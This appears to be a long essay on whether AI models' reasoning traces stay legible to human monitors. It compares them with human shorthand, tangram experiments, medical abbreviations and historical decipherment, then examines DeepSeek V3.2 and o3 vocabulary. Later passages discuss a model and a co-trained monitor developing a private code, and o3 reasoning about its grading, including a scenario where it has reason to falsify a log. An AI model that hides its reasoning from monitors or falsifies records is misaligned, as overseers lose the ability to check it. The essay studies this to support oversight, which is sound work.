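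In *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion*, Rogers, Fay and Maybery (2013) asked 100 students to describe 18 abstract shapes for themselves or for one, four or nine other people. As in earlier work, descriptions for others were longer. The size of the audience made no difference, so the writers seem to have distinguished only between themselves and everyone else.

Rogers and his colleagues then gave the descriptions to new students, who matched each set of 18 to the 18 shapes. Guessing would get about one right, or 5.6%. Readers did moderately better with descriptions meant for others than with private ones, by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.49). If the scores followed a bell curve, the average reader of a public set did better than about 69% of those who read a private set. Many readers of private sets must still have outscored readers of public ones.

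### What each side can claim from 49%

People who expect compressed reasoning to stay readable can point out that strangers identified about half the figures from descriptions averaging five words. These strangers had no training in the writer's habits and could not ask what a word meant. A patient reader with more context might have done better.

People who expect private language to drift can point out that the other half failed under fairly easy conditions. The writer and reader spoke the same language, and the writer hadn't used the notes long enough for the words to acquire new meanings. A model's vocabulary can change throughout training.

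The readers also had a list of possible answers in front of them. The word "swan" may be enough to choose a curved figure over a jagged one, but no one could draw the figure from it. Someone who monitors a reasoning trace often has to reconstruct a thought without such a list, which is harder than recognising it.

Errors matter more in reasoning than in a set of separate labels, so a score of 49% on isolated labels does not mean that a reader could follow half of all arguments written in the same style. If an argument has five steps and a reader has an independent 49% chance of understanding each one, the reader will understand the whole argument about 3% of the time (0.49⁵). At 60% per step the figure is 8%, and at 86% it is 47%. Readers should do better than this with real arguments, because understanding one step usually helps with the next.

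### Common ground and what survives abbreviation

A few words were enough for strangers when the writer used an image that most people could see in the figure, but descriptions usually failed when the image came from an association peculiar to the writer. Rogers and colleagues note that the descriptions people wrote for themselves contained more of these idiosyncratic images.

*Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) lists names that people have given to a single tangram, a figure made from the seven pieces of a Chinese puzzle, including "the rice bag", "the whale" and "the complacent one". Someone who hears "the whale" knows roughly what outline to look for, but "the complacent one" helps only if the listener also happens to see a smug expression in the figure. The names are about equally short, so brevity alone does not determine whether a stranger can use them.

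Psychologists explain such differences by common ground, the knowledge that writer and reader share and can rely on each other to have. Clark and Bangerter give a more exact definition. A fact *p* is common ground for two people, A and B, when the following condition holds:

(i) A and B have information that *p* and that (i).

The condition is self-referential by design. Both people must know *p* and know that they share it. Otherwise the speaker has no reason to leave *p* out, and the listener has no reason to fill the gap with it.

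Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, give the example of Anne, who mentions a man Pierre met the day before. Pierre may have met many people, but he can rule out most of them because he knows Anne hasn't heard about them. If he met eight people and Anne knows about only one, common ground supplies all 3 bits (log₂ 8) that her words leave out. An eavesdropper who has a list of the eight but doesn't know which one Anne has heard about still has eight candidates.

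Clark and Bangerter divide common ground into two kinds. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same group. Two people who learn at a party that they both teach at the University of Illinois can talk about "the stadium" without saying which one. Personal common ground comes from what two people have seen or discussed together, such as a cup of coffee on the table between them.

A stranger who reads a private note normally shares only communal knowledge with its writer. That is enough to understand "the whale", because most people know what whales look like, but not a name based on the writer's own memories. Friends share more knowledge than strangers do. In another 1989 study, described by Rogers and colleagues, Fussell and Krauss found that when someone wrote descriptions for a friend, the friend understood them better than a stranger did.

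When a stranger understands a private note, it is partly luck. Someone who writes "the whale" for their own use may not have considered whether anyone else would see a whale.

In a reasoning trace, the problem and the opening lines can replace some personal common ground, but they don't explain a word that acquired a special use during training.

People can sometimes fill a gap in a message by considering what would stand out to both parties. In an experiment that Clark and Bangerter describe, a student handed passers-by a photograph of four types of flower and asked them to describe the colour of "this flower". When one flower stood out slightly, 55% of people described it straight away, but only 15% described a flower when none stood out. The rest asked the student which one he meant, which a reader of a finished trace cannot do.

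### How partners shorten their descriptions

To study how shorthand develops with use, psychologists ask people to describe the same things repeatedly. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), pairs of students sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with an identical set of 12 tangram figures. One student, the director, described the figures in order so that the other, the matcher, could put them in the same sequence. The two could talk as much as they liked, and they played six rounds with the figures in a new order each time.

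One director began by describing a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the director called it just "the ice skater". Descriptions also got shorter across the eight pairs as a whole.

| Measure | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | About 1 |
| Figures placed after one simple description and an acceptance | 18% | 84% |
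| Figures for which the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |

The pairs made mistakes in only 2% of placements, so the shorter descriptions worked very well for the people who had developed them. The task required the same amount of information in every round, since choosing the first of 12 figures always takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. But by the sixth round the director could convey that information in a fifth of the words used in the first.

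Descriptions also became shorter within each round, as fewer figures were left to choose from. In the first round, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each position. By the sixth round the reduction was only 0.4 words, although the number of remaining figures fell just as quickly. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that by then the partners were relying more on names they had agreed on than on how many figures remained.

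An outsider could probably still identify "the ice skater", because other people know what an ice skater looks like. Other names would help an outsider far less. One pair never agreed on how to see a figure, so the director called it "your monk and my machine gun". Both of them understood, but an outsider would have to look for one figure that fits two very different descriptions.

People can also keep using an agreed name after the reason for it is gone. In another experiment described by Clark and Bangerter, people who had to distinguish three shoes called one of them "the dress shoe". When the other two shoes disappeared, most continued to say "the dress shoe" to the same partner, although "the shoe" would have been enough. They tended to drop the extra word when they got a new partner. This is a reason to be careful about reading meaning into every word of a trace, since people kept saying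 "dress" when they no longer needed it to tell the shoes apart.

### Whether shortening needs a partner

In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's explanation, the director can safely use a shorter name only because the matcher has shown that they understand it. Krauss and Weinheimer had already found support for this in 1966. Some of their participants described figures to a partner who responded, while others spoke into a tape recorder for a future listener. In one example, "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" eventually became "the martini". According to Clark and Bangerter, the average description fell from ten words to two when a partner responded, but did not get shorter when nobody did.

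In *Foundations of Representation*, Garrod, Fay and colleagues (2007) found something similar with drawings. People repeatedly drew the same set of concepts in a game like Pictionary. Repetition alone did not make the drawings simpler, but they became simpler when a partner responded. People who had taken no part in the exchange then had trouble interpreting them. Garrod and colleagues argued that information had moved from the drawings into the partners' memory of how they had used them. Levin and Kitty's initials work in much the same way, since most of the message is in what the two already know.

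People can shorten their descriptions without a partner's responses, which gives a model without a listener a human counterpart. In the 2013 experiment by Rogers and colleagues, students described the same 18 shapes four times without any response, and their descriptions became shorter each time. The decline was about the same in every group, whether the students were writing for themselves or for others.

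It is not clear why this result differs from the one with the tape recorder. Writing takes more effort than speaking, so the students may have become tired of typing the same details. They may also have learned which features distinguished the shapes. Either way, people can shorten their messages when writing alone, so some of the fall in word count between partners might have happened without a partner. This complicates the common practice, described in the review *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies*, of treating that fall as a sign that partners have built common ground.

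The two ways of shortening messages could affect readability differently, since only a partner can object to a name that makes no sense to anyone else. Rogers and colleagues gave readers only the first-round descriptions, so they did not test whether the later, shorter ones were harder to understand. We would learn more about reasoning traces from that comparison than from anything else in the experiment.

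### Overhearers and newcomers

Reading a model's reasoning trace is similar to overhearing a conversation. In *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (Schober and Clark, 1989), overhearers listened to one person tell a partner how to arrange tangram figures, and tried to arrange the same figures themselves. They heard the same words as the partner but placed fewer figures correctly. Overhearers who started listening late, after the pair had settled on short names for the figures, did worse than those who listened from the start.

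The late listeners had missed the conversation in which the names got their meanings. Someone who sees only a finished model's traces has similarly missed how its use of "watchers" changed. But even people who listened from the beginning did worse than the matchers, so hearing the whole conversation was not enough to do as well as they did.

Unlike an overhearer, a matcher can control the conversation. One of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's matchers told the director to wait because she had lost a figure she had already identified. The director continues when the matcher is ready, even if an overhearer is still lost. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024) also distinguishes people who build an understanding together from people who receive only the result, and applies this distinction to language models, which learn about conversation from dialogues between other people. When a person reads a model's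 reasoning, the person is the overhearer instead.

The comparison probably exaggerates the reader's difficulties in one respect, because a reader, unlike a listener, can return to an earlier line and compare two uses of a word. Rogers and colleagues found that outsiders identified more shapes from written transcripts of discussions about them than from descriptions by people working alone.

Directors with a live audience seem to have started with a brief description and relied on their partners to ask for more. In pairs, their opening descriptions averaged 13.8 words, and across the group sizes their openings were not significantly longer than descriptions people wrote for themselves. Clearer openings were not the reason for the difference. The transcripts also included the clarifications that followed, and often more than one way of seeing a shape. One shape was called an "ice skater", a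 "ballerina", a "T man" and a "piranha fish". A reasoning trace that returns to the same idea in different words might help its reader in a similar way.

People who have developed shorthand with one partner can usually drop it with another. *Do You Know What I Know?* reports an experiment in which children described tangrams over four rounds and then continued with a new partner. When the new partner had missed the earlier rounds, the children's opening descriptions, which had shortened from an average of 32.4 words to 15.1, lengthened to 33.1. They lengthened only from 14.2 to 18.7 words when the new partner had overheard those rounds, and not at all when the new partner had been included in the earlier conversation.

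The children could therefore still give full descriptions after they had begun using short names. They expanded the names when a listener needed it, and by roughly the right amount. But they could see that the newcomer was new. In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), speakers likewise had to judge what they could assume about people they had not worked with. A model rewarded only for correct results never has to judge what it can assume about the reader of its trace.

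### What feedback from readers can change

Writers find it hard to judge on their own what a reader will miss. *Lifting the curse of knowing* builds on earlier findings that people who know a speaker is being sarcastic overestimate how easily someone without that knowledge will notice the sarcasm. Similarly, a person who already knows that "the complacent one" means a certain tangram may think the name is obvious.

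Traxler and Gernsbacher (1992) tested whether very limited feedback could help writers. Writers described geometric figures, and readers used the descriptions to choose each figure from a set of similar ones. Half the writers learned how well their readers had done. These writers improved their descriptions more than the others did, although nobody had told them which words were confusing or how to fix them.

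In a second experiment, half the writers received feedback twice on one set of figures, and then everyone described a new set. Those who had received feedback wrote better descriptions of the new figures too, so they had apparently learned something general about what readers need, not just better names for the original figures. The feedback was a score, which a developer could in principle also give a model.

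Feedback had a different effect in the tangram conversations, where it let partners use names that outsiders found harder to understand. This may be because a speaker can rely on a regular partner's memory of earlier rounds, while a writer who has to satisfy unfamiliar readers must explain more. If a developer always rewarded a model for being understood by the same AI monitor, and trained the monitor alongside it, the two might develop a private code. Regularly bringing in new readers should make this less likely.

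Fussell and Krauss's three-way comparison is the experiment that would carry over best to models, with steps in an argument replacing the figures. A model would solve problems as usual, then explain the same reasoning in writing for a stranger. Readers would answer questions about particular intermediate steps, using either the original trace or the explanation. The model would answer the same questions from its own trace, to show how much even the writer could recover.

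The questions would have to be about what the model did, because a good reader can often solve the problem without the trace. A third group should therefore see only the problem and the final answer. If this group answers 40% of the questions correctly, people with the original trace answer 70%, and people with the explanation answer 90%, then the trace adds 30 percentage points and the explanation adds 50. The trace therefore provides 60% of the explanation's benefit. Without the third group, the 70% score would make the trace look more readable than it is.

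The explanation would also need checking, since a model might describe neater reasoning than it actually used. Researchers could plant a clue or false assumption in some problems and ask readers whether the model had used it. Changing the clue and rerunning the model would give some evidence of whether it had. Repeating the test with traces from early and late in training, and timing the readers, would show whether the reasoning was becoming harder to recover or only slower to read.

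## What it has taken to decipher experts' private notes

The tangram experiments used figures that people had never seen and would never need again, but doctors abbreviate all day in notes that their colleagues rely on. Several research teams have measured how well other people can read these notes. Historians have also studied the private papers of scientists and writers, some of which took decades to understand.

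### Abbreviations in hospital notes

In *Ambiguous abbreviations*, Sheppard, Weidner and Zakai (2008) counted the abbreviations in notes from a children's department at a large hospital in Birmingham, England. They found 221 in 25 handover sheets, which staff use to pass on patients to colleagues, and 3,668 in 168 sets of medical notes, an average of about nine per sheet and 22 per set of notes.

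*Medical abbreviations* (Walsh and Gurwitz, 2008) reports that paediatric doctors recognised 56 to 94% of the abbreviations, while other health professionals, including doctors from other departments, recognised about half. Hospital Pharmacy Europe's *Warning over risk of medical abbreviations* puts the other professionals' range at 31 to 63%. It describes the paediatricians' figure as the share they agreed on, which is not quite the same, since doctors can agree on a wrong meaning.

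Some abbreviations have several established meanings. "TOF" can stand for tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect, or tracheo-oesophageal fistula, an abnormal opening between the windpipe and the gullet. Babies can be born with either, so the patient's age doesn't show which is meant. Age is more useful for "BPD", which can mean a lung disease of premature babies or borderline personality disorder.

After reading the audit, either Walsh or Gurwitz reread a clinic note they had written earlier that day and found 35 abbreviations, all of which had seemed unambiguous to the writer. Walsh and Gurwitz also describe a doctor's order for "insulin 6U", meaning six units. A nurse read the "U" as a zero and gave the patient 60. One misread letter can make an otherwise clear order dangerous, although Walsh and Gurwitz say that many of the abbreviations in the audit have not been linked to actual harm.

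Medical training alone is not enough to read another specialty's notes. *No BLT*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which doctors interpreted acronyms from five specialties. Oncologists got 71.6% right and paediatricians 55.4%. No participant in any of the studies the review covers identified every acronym. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* cites an Australian study of family doctors, the intended readers of such letters. They saw the six most common abbreviations from a local hospital's discharge letters, in context, and up to 47% of the doctors misread them.

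Most of these abbreviations are shared across a profession, so they are less private than notes to oneself. But *Diagnosis decoded*, a 2025 study of German discharge summaries, found that rare abbreviations were often specific to one hospital or even one physician, so a medical dictionary is little help with those.

### Lay readers, doctors and a language model

*Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system* (Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues, 2022) compared several kinds of reader on the same 30 snippets. Clinicians had written the snippets for the study and supplied the correct meanings. Each human group had only three people, and the researchers told them to skip any abbreviation they were not reasonably confident about. The doctors and medical students could not look anything up.

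| Reader | Expanded correctly | Expanded wrongly | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 28.6% | 6.3% | 65.1% |
| Lay people with Google | 74.5% | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| Medical students | 88.7% | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| Physicians | 88.7% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| Language model | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Lay people scored badly mainly because they skipped many abbreviations. When they offered a meaning, it was right about 83% of the time. Using a search engine more than doubled the number of abbreviations they attempted, but also slightly increased the number they got wrong. The physicians' score probably understates what they understood, because they sometimes left routine terms such as "cm" unexpanded.

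Using a search engine, three people with no medical training deciphered about three quarters of the experts' shorthand, but only because other people had already written the meanings down on the web.

The language model depended on the same public record. Rajkomar and colleagues took ordinary health pages from the web and used a program to replace full terms with abbreviations from a dictionary, so that "Patients with atrial fibrillation can have chest pain" became "pts with af can have cp". The model then learned to restore the full terms. It could use context to correctly expand "pt" as "patient", "physical therapy" and "prothrombin time" within a single sentence.

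The model also worked on real hospital notes. A physician checked 154 of its expansions from each of two collections, all for abbreviations the original writers had used, and judged 147 correct in one collection and 150 in the other. These figures exclude abbreviations the model failed to detect. When it correctly identified an abbreviation, the meaning it gave always came from the dictionary used in its training, so the study does not show that it could decode an abbreviation invented by one physician.

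### Notes in a published system

Historical notes are harder to score because nobody can ask the writer what they meant. The easiest cases are those in which the writer used a published system.

Samuel Pepys, an English naval official, kept a diary from 1660 to 1669 in a shorthand that Thomas Shelton had published in 1626. He left it to Magdalene College, Cambridge. In 1819 a student called John Smith began to transcribe it, thinking it was in a secret code. Smith started to work out what the symbols stood for by comparing Pepys's shorthand account of Charles II's escape after the Battle of Worcester with his account of it in ordinary writing.

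Smith finished in 1822, and only later learned that the shorthand was a published system and that Pepys's library held its textbook. The diary runs to about 1.25 million words, so he averaged roughly 1,100 a day, including the time he spent working out the shorthand. An abridged edition came out in 1825, and the complete text has been in print since the 1970s. Little was lost, but Smith needed a parallel text, an enormous sample and three years.

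The logician Kurt Gödel also used a published system, Gabelsberger shorthand, which he learned at school between 1919 and 1921. About four million people are said to have used it before a newer German system replaced it in 1924. The University of Helsinki's *Gabelsberger stenography* explains that a single loop or stroke stands for each letter. Instead of writing a vowel in the middle of a word, writers often show it by raising, lowering or rounding the neighbouring consonants. They also drop endings that a reader can supply from German grammar, and use single signs for common words.

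Even an experienced reader of Gödel's shorthand has to combine grammar with an understanding of the subject and, in the Helsinki researchers' words, "a clear dose of guesswork", although his handwriting is neat and his textbooks survive. A reader who knows the shorthand but not the logic will struggle to choose between possible endings.

Few people have both skills, so the deciphering of Gödel's notes is far less complete than that of Pepys's diary. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, several thousand pages of the notes were almost untouched when an EU project began work on them. Editors had planned to include material from his mathematical workbooks in his *Collected Works* but had to leave it out, according to *Future tasks for Gödel scholars* (Dawson and Dawson, 2005). An English translation of the notes behind his incompleteness theorems, his most famous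 results, has since appeared.

Gödel's philosophical remarks fill another 15 notebooks. The publisher brought out six volumes of his *Philosophische Notizbücher / Philosophical Notebooks* between 2019 and 2025 and announced a seventh for 2026, 48 years after his death. These notes can be recovered, but only as fast as a handful of specialists can work.

### Notes that needed an equal in the field

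Other experts wrote in ordinary notation and left out the argument. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann, who died in 1866, left pages of calculations on the zeta function, which is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Carl Ludwig Siegel, a leading number theorist, published a study of these pages in 1932. He found that none of them were close to a finished text, that unrelated formulas shared a page, and that Riemann had often written only one side of an equation.

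From this material Siegel extracted what mathematicians now call the Riemann–Siegel formula. Its main part gives the value of the zeta function, apart from a known rotation, at height *t* on the line that interested Riemann most:

*Z*(*t*) ≈ 2 × the sum of cos(*θ*(*t*) − *t* ln *n*) / √*n*, for *n* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Here *θ*(*t*) is an angle that can be calculated separately, and *N* is the whole-number part of √(*t*/2π). At *t* = 1,000, √(1,000/2π) is about 12.6, so the sum has 12 terms. The earlier standard method needed hundreds. Godfrey Hardy and John Littlewood had found the main sum independently in the 1920s, but Riemann's pages also contained a way to calculate the remaining error, which was still new when Siegel published it. Mathematicians still use the formula.

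Siegel could do this because he could derive the mathematics himself. A half-written equation was a strong hint to someone who could work out what might belong on the other side. He also had to supply error estimates that Riemann had not written down. So the published result, which took 66 years to produce, is partly a decipherment and partly new work.

Srinivasa Ramanujan, who died in 1920, left notebooks containing more than 3,000 mathematical results, nearly all without proof. He did much of his working on a slate, because paper was expensive, and copied down only the conclusions. Two English mathematicians, G. N. Watson and B. M. Wilson, began to edit the notebooks in the late 1920s but never finished. Bruce Berndt took up the task in the 1970s and published five volumes between 1985 and 1998. In 1976 George Andrews came across more of Ramanujan's pages in a Cambridge library, and he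 and Berndt published another five volumes on those, the last in 2018.

Mathematicians have now proved nearly all of Ramanujan's results, but they often don't know how he found them. A modern proof may use methods he had never seen. Similarly, an expert may show that a line in a reasoning trace is true without recovering the reasoning that led to it.

### Notes that still resist

Charles Dickens learned a shorthand called Brachygraphy as a young reporter and then altered it. In *Decoding Dickens*, Bowles and Wood (2024) say that both the system and his idiosyncratic use of it have made his shorthand hard to read. Missing vowels are one problem. In an example from the University of Leicester's *The secret behind Scrooge*, anyone who knows that the text concerns *A Christmas Carol* can easily read "CRTCHT" as "Cratchit". But "b" followed by "d" could be "bad", "bed", "bid" or "bud", and only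 the surrounding words can supply the two bits (log₂ 4) needed to choose among them.

Dickens also made up signs of his own. In a notebook where he explained some of them, "@" stands for "about" and an angular "t" for "extraordinary". A reader might guess the first but could not work out the second from the rules of the published system.

For more than a century, scholars could not decipher one of his letters, a single page on headed paper from his home, Tavistock House. In 2021 the universities of Leicester and Foggia put it online and offered £300 for a full or partial solution. Sarkar Daily reports that 16 people sent in solutions and none deciphered the whole letter. The winner, surnamed Baggs, spent about six months on it, mostly after work, according to *The code of Charles Dickens shorthand* (2022). By February 2022, the entrants and the project's experts had deciphered about 70%.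 The letter was an 1859 complaint to the editor of *The Times*, whose clerk had rejected an advertisement for a new literary publication.

Up to twenty volunteers then continued with other manuscripts. The Dickens Code, the project that ran the competition, lists eight notebook pieces these volunteers have transcribed for the first time. Parts of Dickens's shorthand remain unread.

Smith, a student, deciphered Pepys's diary of 1.25 million words with the help of a parallel text, and he could test each guess on thousands of other pages. A one-page letter by Dickens remained undeciphered for a long time. Its readers had very little text to test their guesses on, and their manual no longer matched what Dickens wrote. Both writers started from a published system, so the existence of a manual does not explain the difference.

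Carl Friedrich Gauss's mathematical diary shows how much notes by the same writer can vary in difficulty. He began it in 1796, at 18, and its brief Latin entries fill 19 small pages. In one he wrote "ΕΥΡΗΚΑ! num = Δ + Δ + Δ". A mathematician can quickly see that he had proved that every whole number is the sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on), as in 14 = 10 + 3 + 1. Three months later he wrote "Vicimus GEGAN" ("We have conquered GEGAN"), and nobody could say what GEGAN was.

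In the annotated edition, Gauss's *Abdruck des Tagebuchs (Notizenjournals) mit Erläuterungen*, the editors compared the entries with his letters, his published books and the calculations he had scribbled in a textbook. They concluded that he had put the second entry the wrong way round, because as written it states something he must have known for at least a year. The first editor, Felix Klein, predicted in 1901 that some entries would never make sense. In the later edition, Ludwig Schlesinger wrote that most of them were now clear and that the editors had been unable to explain the few without a comment. "Vicimus GEGAN" has no comment of its own, but another editor, Alfred Loewy, suggested under an entry from five days earlier that it might record progress in solving algebraic equations.

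The historian Kurt-R. Biermann took it to be about the arithmetic-geometric mean instead, reading the letters backwards as the initials of a Latin phrase. A forum thread begun by zy_, *A question on Gauss Vicimus GEGAN*, sets out his argument. To find this mean of two numbers, replace them with their ordinary average and the square root of their product, and repeat until the two results meet. Starting from 1 and √2, the first step gives 1.2071 and 1.1892, and the second gives 1.1982 and 1.1981. Gauss later found a deep connection between this mean and the lemniscate, a curve shaped like a figure of eight.

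In 1997 Hartmut Grosser found a sheet in Gauss's handwriting at the Göttingen observatory. It had "GEGAN" on it several times, the reversed form "NAGEG", and a drawing that looks like a lemniscate. Biermann considered his reading confirmed, although he admitted he could not be sure what the "E" stood for.

A contributor to the thread accepts that the entry may concern the mean but doubts the rest. Gauss began to study the lemniscate in January 1797, more than two months after he wrote "Vicimus GEGAN", and did not record the numerical match between the curve and the mean until May 1799. The contributor thinks we may never know what he discovered that day, which seems fair. The sheet strongly suggests that the word was a reversible set of initials and had something to do with the lemniscate at some point, but the sketch does not show what Gauss had in mind in October 1796.

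### Knowledge that never reached the page

All these readers assumed that the writer had put down enough to work from. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case where the written accounts were not enough. In the early 1970s, several British laboratories were trying to build a TEA laser, a new kind of carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had recently announced. Collins reported in 1974 that no team had succeeded using written accounts alone. The teams that built a working laser had all been in personal contact with people who already had one. Talking to someone who knew about the laser but had never made it work was not sufficient.

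These accounts were uncoded and their readers were experts in the same field, but the builders did not know everything that made their lasers work. For instance, one electrical connection had to be short. Some early builders got this right by copying the layout of an existing laser without realising that the length mattered, so they could not have mentioned it in an article, however willing they were to help.

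Long reasoning has to pass through a model's trace, but what the model computes between tokens can affect the result without appearing there, as the short connection did. A reader could then decode every word correctly and still miss the reason for a decision.

### The notes nobody reads

The known cases of decipherment involve only notes that survived and that someone thought worth deciphering. According to an often-repeated story, Riemann's housekeeper threw out some of his papers, and nobody knows whether Siegel could have read those too.

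Suppose 100 experts leave private notes. Their families throw away 60 sets, another 30 sit unread in archives, and scholars decipher eight of the remaining ten. A history of decipherment would show a success rate of 80%. But nobody tried the other 90, so the share of all 100 sets that readers could have deciphered might be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

People also try harder when the writer is famous. Hundreds of mathematicians would like to understand a word that Gauss wrote, and volunteers spent their evenings deciphering Dickens's shorthand. An equally difficult notebook by an ordinary chemist would probably be left undeciphered. Most reasoning traces are like the chemist's notebook, since no single one is important enough to attract a team of scholars.

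Famous decipherments leave out easy successes as well as hopeless failures, because nobody writes a history of a colleague picking up a laboratory notebook and understanding it. We therefore can't use them to estimate what proportion of private notes are recoverable. The hospital audit is more useful for that purpose because it began with a department's everyday notes and reported what readers failed to recognise.

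Some readings can be checked more conclusively than others. Siegel could prove the formula he found in Riemann's papers, and Smith could test his key by whether it produced sensible English for thousands of pages. Gauss's entry "Vicimus GEGAN" allows no such test, and two experts connected it with different branches of mathematics. A sentence in a trace about what a model intends is often closer to Gauss's entry than to Riemann's formula, because no calculation can show what the writer meant. Developers can at least rerun the model on a changed problem, which historians can't do with the people they study.

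### What recovery costs

At Smith's average pace, deciphering a 20,000-word trace would take more than two weeks, which is too slow to stop an AI agent that is about to delete a company's files.

The time spent learning a shorthand is spread over all the pages read in it. Suppose that working out the system takes 1,000 hours and each page then takes six minutes. The average is about 100 hours a page if there are only ten pages, but less than seven minutes if there are 100,000. Dickens's letter is closer to the first case and Pepys's diary to the second. Models produce a vast amount of text, so their output is more like Pepys's diary, but if training changes their shorthand, readers may have to repeat some of the initial work for each new version.

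Riemann's papers don't fit this pattern, because Siegel could have learned how Riemann wrote and still not known how to complete the next equation. If a trace is hard to read because the model skipped difficult steps, a larger sample does little to reduce the effort each page takes. The reader needs to be about as good at the subject as the writer, and a model may be working on something that few people understand.

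Language models can do much of this work. The system that Rajkomar and colleagues built in 2022 expanded medical abbreviations more accurately than the physicians they tested, and such software can process far more notes than any hospital could pay doctors to read. Neural networks were less help with Dickens's shorthand. The Dickens Code's *Twenty-first Century* describes a prototype that had difficulty with his handwriting, with similar-looking symbols and above all with the small amount of surviving shorthand, and it credits people with all the breakthroughs up to then. Much stronger models have appeared since the main decoding effort of 2021 to 2023.

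The lack of an answer key might make reasoning traces hard to decipher, even though there would be plenty of them. Rajkomar and colleagues could create as many training examples as they wanted because they had a dictionary of the abbreviations. Someone would first have to establish the meaning of a word like "watchers", whose use changed during training. Otherwise, a decoder trained on human shorthand may replace an unfamiliar usage with a familiar one and still produce text that reads well. A language model could suggest fifty expansions of GEGAN in a few seconds, but choosing among them would still require evidence like the sheet Grosser found.

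## Whether models' shorthand comes from human notes or from training

A decoder trained on human shorthand can read a model's traces only to the extent that the model learned its shorthand from people, and much of the human evidence applies only under the same condition. If models copy the way people write hurried notes, experiments on such notes are a fair guide to their traces, and people have probably used most of the abbreviations before. But if training produces new shorthand, the traces may use words in senses that no person has given them.

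A language model learns many styles from its initial training, including essays, contracts, forum posts and rough working, and later training can make one of these more common. Using a style learned this way counts as copying here, even if the model doesn't reproduce whole passages. Training creates new shorthand when it produces usages that human text did not contain, either because they help the model reach correct answers or by accident. One model could do both, copying "w/" for "with" from people and starting to use "scoreboard" for its grader during training.

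The two explanations lead to different predictions.

| Evidence | If models copy human notes | If training makes the shorthand |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Abbreviations save letters, as they do for people | Abbreviations save tokens |
| Mistakes | Human slips, such as typing errors, appear | Human slips have no reason to appear |
| History | The style exists before reinforcement learning, which makes it more common | New usages appear during reinforcement learning |
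| Separate training runs | Runs from one starting model develop similar shorthand | Runs may develop different shorthand |

The prediction about tokens holds only if a length penalty drives the change. Drift need not save anything.

### DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviations

1a3orn looked for signs of copying in DeepSeek V3.2, whose traces anyone can read in full. The model had to work out the order of a series of events named after animals. 1a3orn could generate endless such puzzles, so the model had almost certainly not seen any particular one before. Using simple counts, 1a3orn confirmed that the model's traces lose verbs and spaces as they go on.

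DeepSeek's length penalty is an obvious possible explanation for the shorthand, so 1a3orn checked whether the shorthand saved tokens. In one trace, the model abbreviated the names of animals. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, but "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat", "Ct", "Bird" and "Bd" are all one token. The full names of these four animals therefore take four tokens, and the abbreviations take six.

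The abbreviations might still have saved tokens later in the trace, because how text splits into tokens depends on the neighbouring characters. 1a3orn therefore took a later passage of 92 tokens and spelled out only the shortened words, which brought it down to 89 tokens. "Dg" saves a person a letter, so it makes sense as an imitation of someone's notes, but it would be of little use to a model inventing a code to save tokens.

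Most of the Chinese phrases in V3.2's English fit the context, such as 至少 ("at least"), but a few contain a wrong character that sounds like the right one. Another forum user noticed the model writing 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("don't know either"). The final characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*. People who type Chinese phonetically enter the sound and choose a character from a list, so they can easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't type this way, so it probably learned the mistake from something a person had typed.

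The shorthand of a much larger model also shows signs of human origin. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a trillion-parameter model to reason, without any human-written examples of reasoning. Its traces include "brain fart" for a suspected mistake, "wing it" before a guess, and "jk". Tang and colleagues think this slang comes from internet forums in the model's initial training text. That is only a hypothesis, but rewarding correct mathematics seems unlikely to have produced such slang.

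### What a finished model cannot reveal

A model's parameters do not change while it writes an answer, so when a trace becomes terser as it goes on, the model is using a style it already had. The trace does not show how the model got that style. 1a3orn would have needed traces from before and during reinforcement learning to find out whether that training created the shorthand or only made it more common.

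The token count is also a more limited test than it seems, because 1a3orn spelled out the abbreviations but did not restore the missing verbs. Leaving out a word like "is" saves a token, so a length penalty may explain the clipped sentences even if it doesn't explain "Dg". Training also wouldn't quickly remove a habit that wastes only three tokens.

A bigger gap is that 1a3orn looked at spelling, missing words and mixed languages, none of which would reveal a familiar English word used in a new sense. After reading hundreds of traces from various open models, 1a3orn concluded that the models always imitate human shorthand. But someone reading for general impressions could easily miss such a word, for example "watchers".

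### The words o3 uses

The main evidence that the shorthand comes from training is from OpenAI's o3. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues compared the words in its traces with web text from around 2017, looking for extreme differences in frequency. "Overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common in the traces. If a word appears once in every 10 million words online, an increase that large would make it appear six times in every thousand words of reasoning.

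The odd words were even more common when o3 answered GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than in their study of scheming, although tests of misbehaviour might be expected to provoke odd reasoning. 1a3orn had guessed that the public was seeing roughly the strangest one in a thousand examples, but withdrew the guess after another commenter pointed to the counts.

No human style uses "overshadow" this often, so simple imitation is a poor explanation. But a frequency count can't show that a word has changed its meaning, or which stage of training was responsible. Researchers need earlier versions of the model to find that out.

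In a March 2026 OpenAI post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied o3 at several points in its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. "Metagaming" is their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. They used five test scenarios, including one in which the model records measurements that exceed a limit and has a reason to falsify the log.

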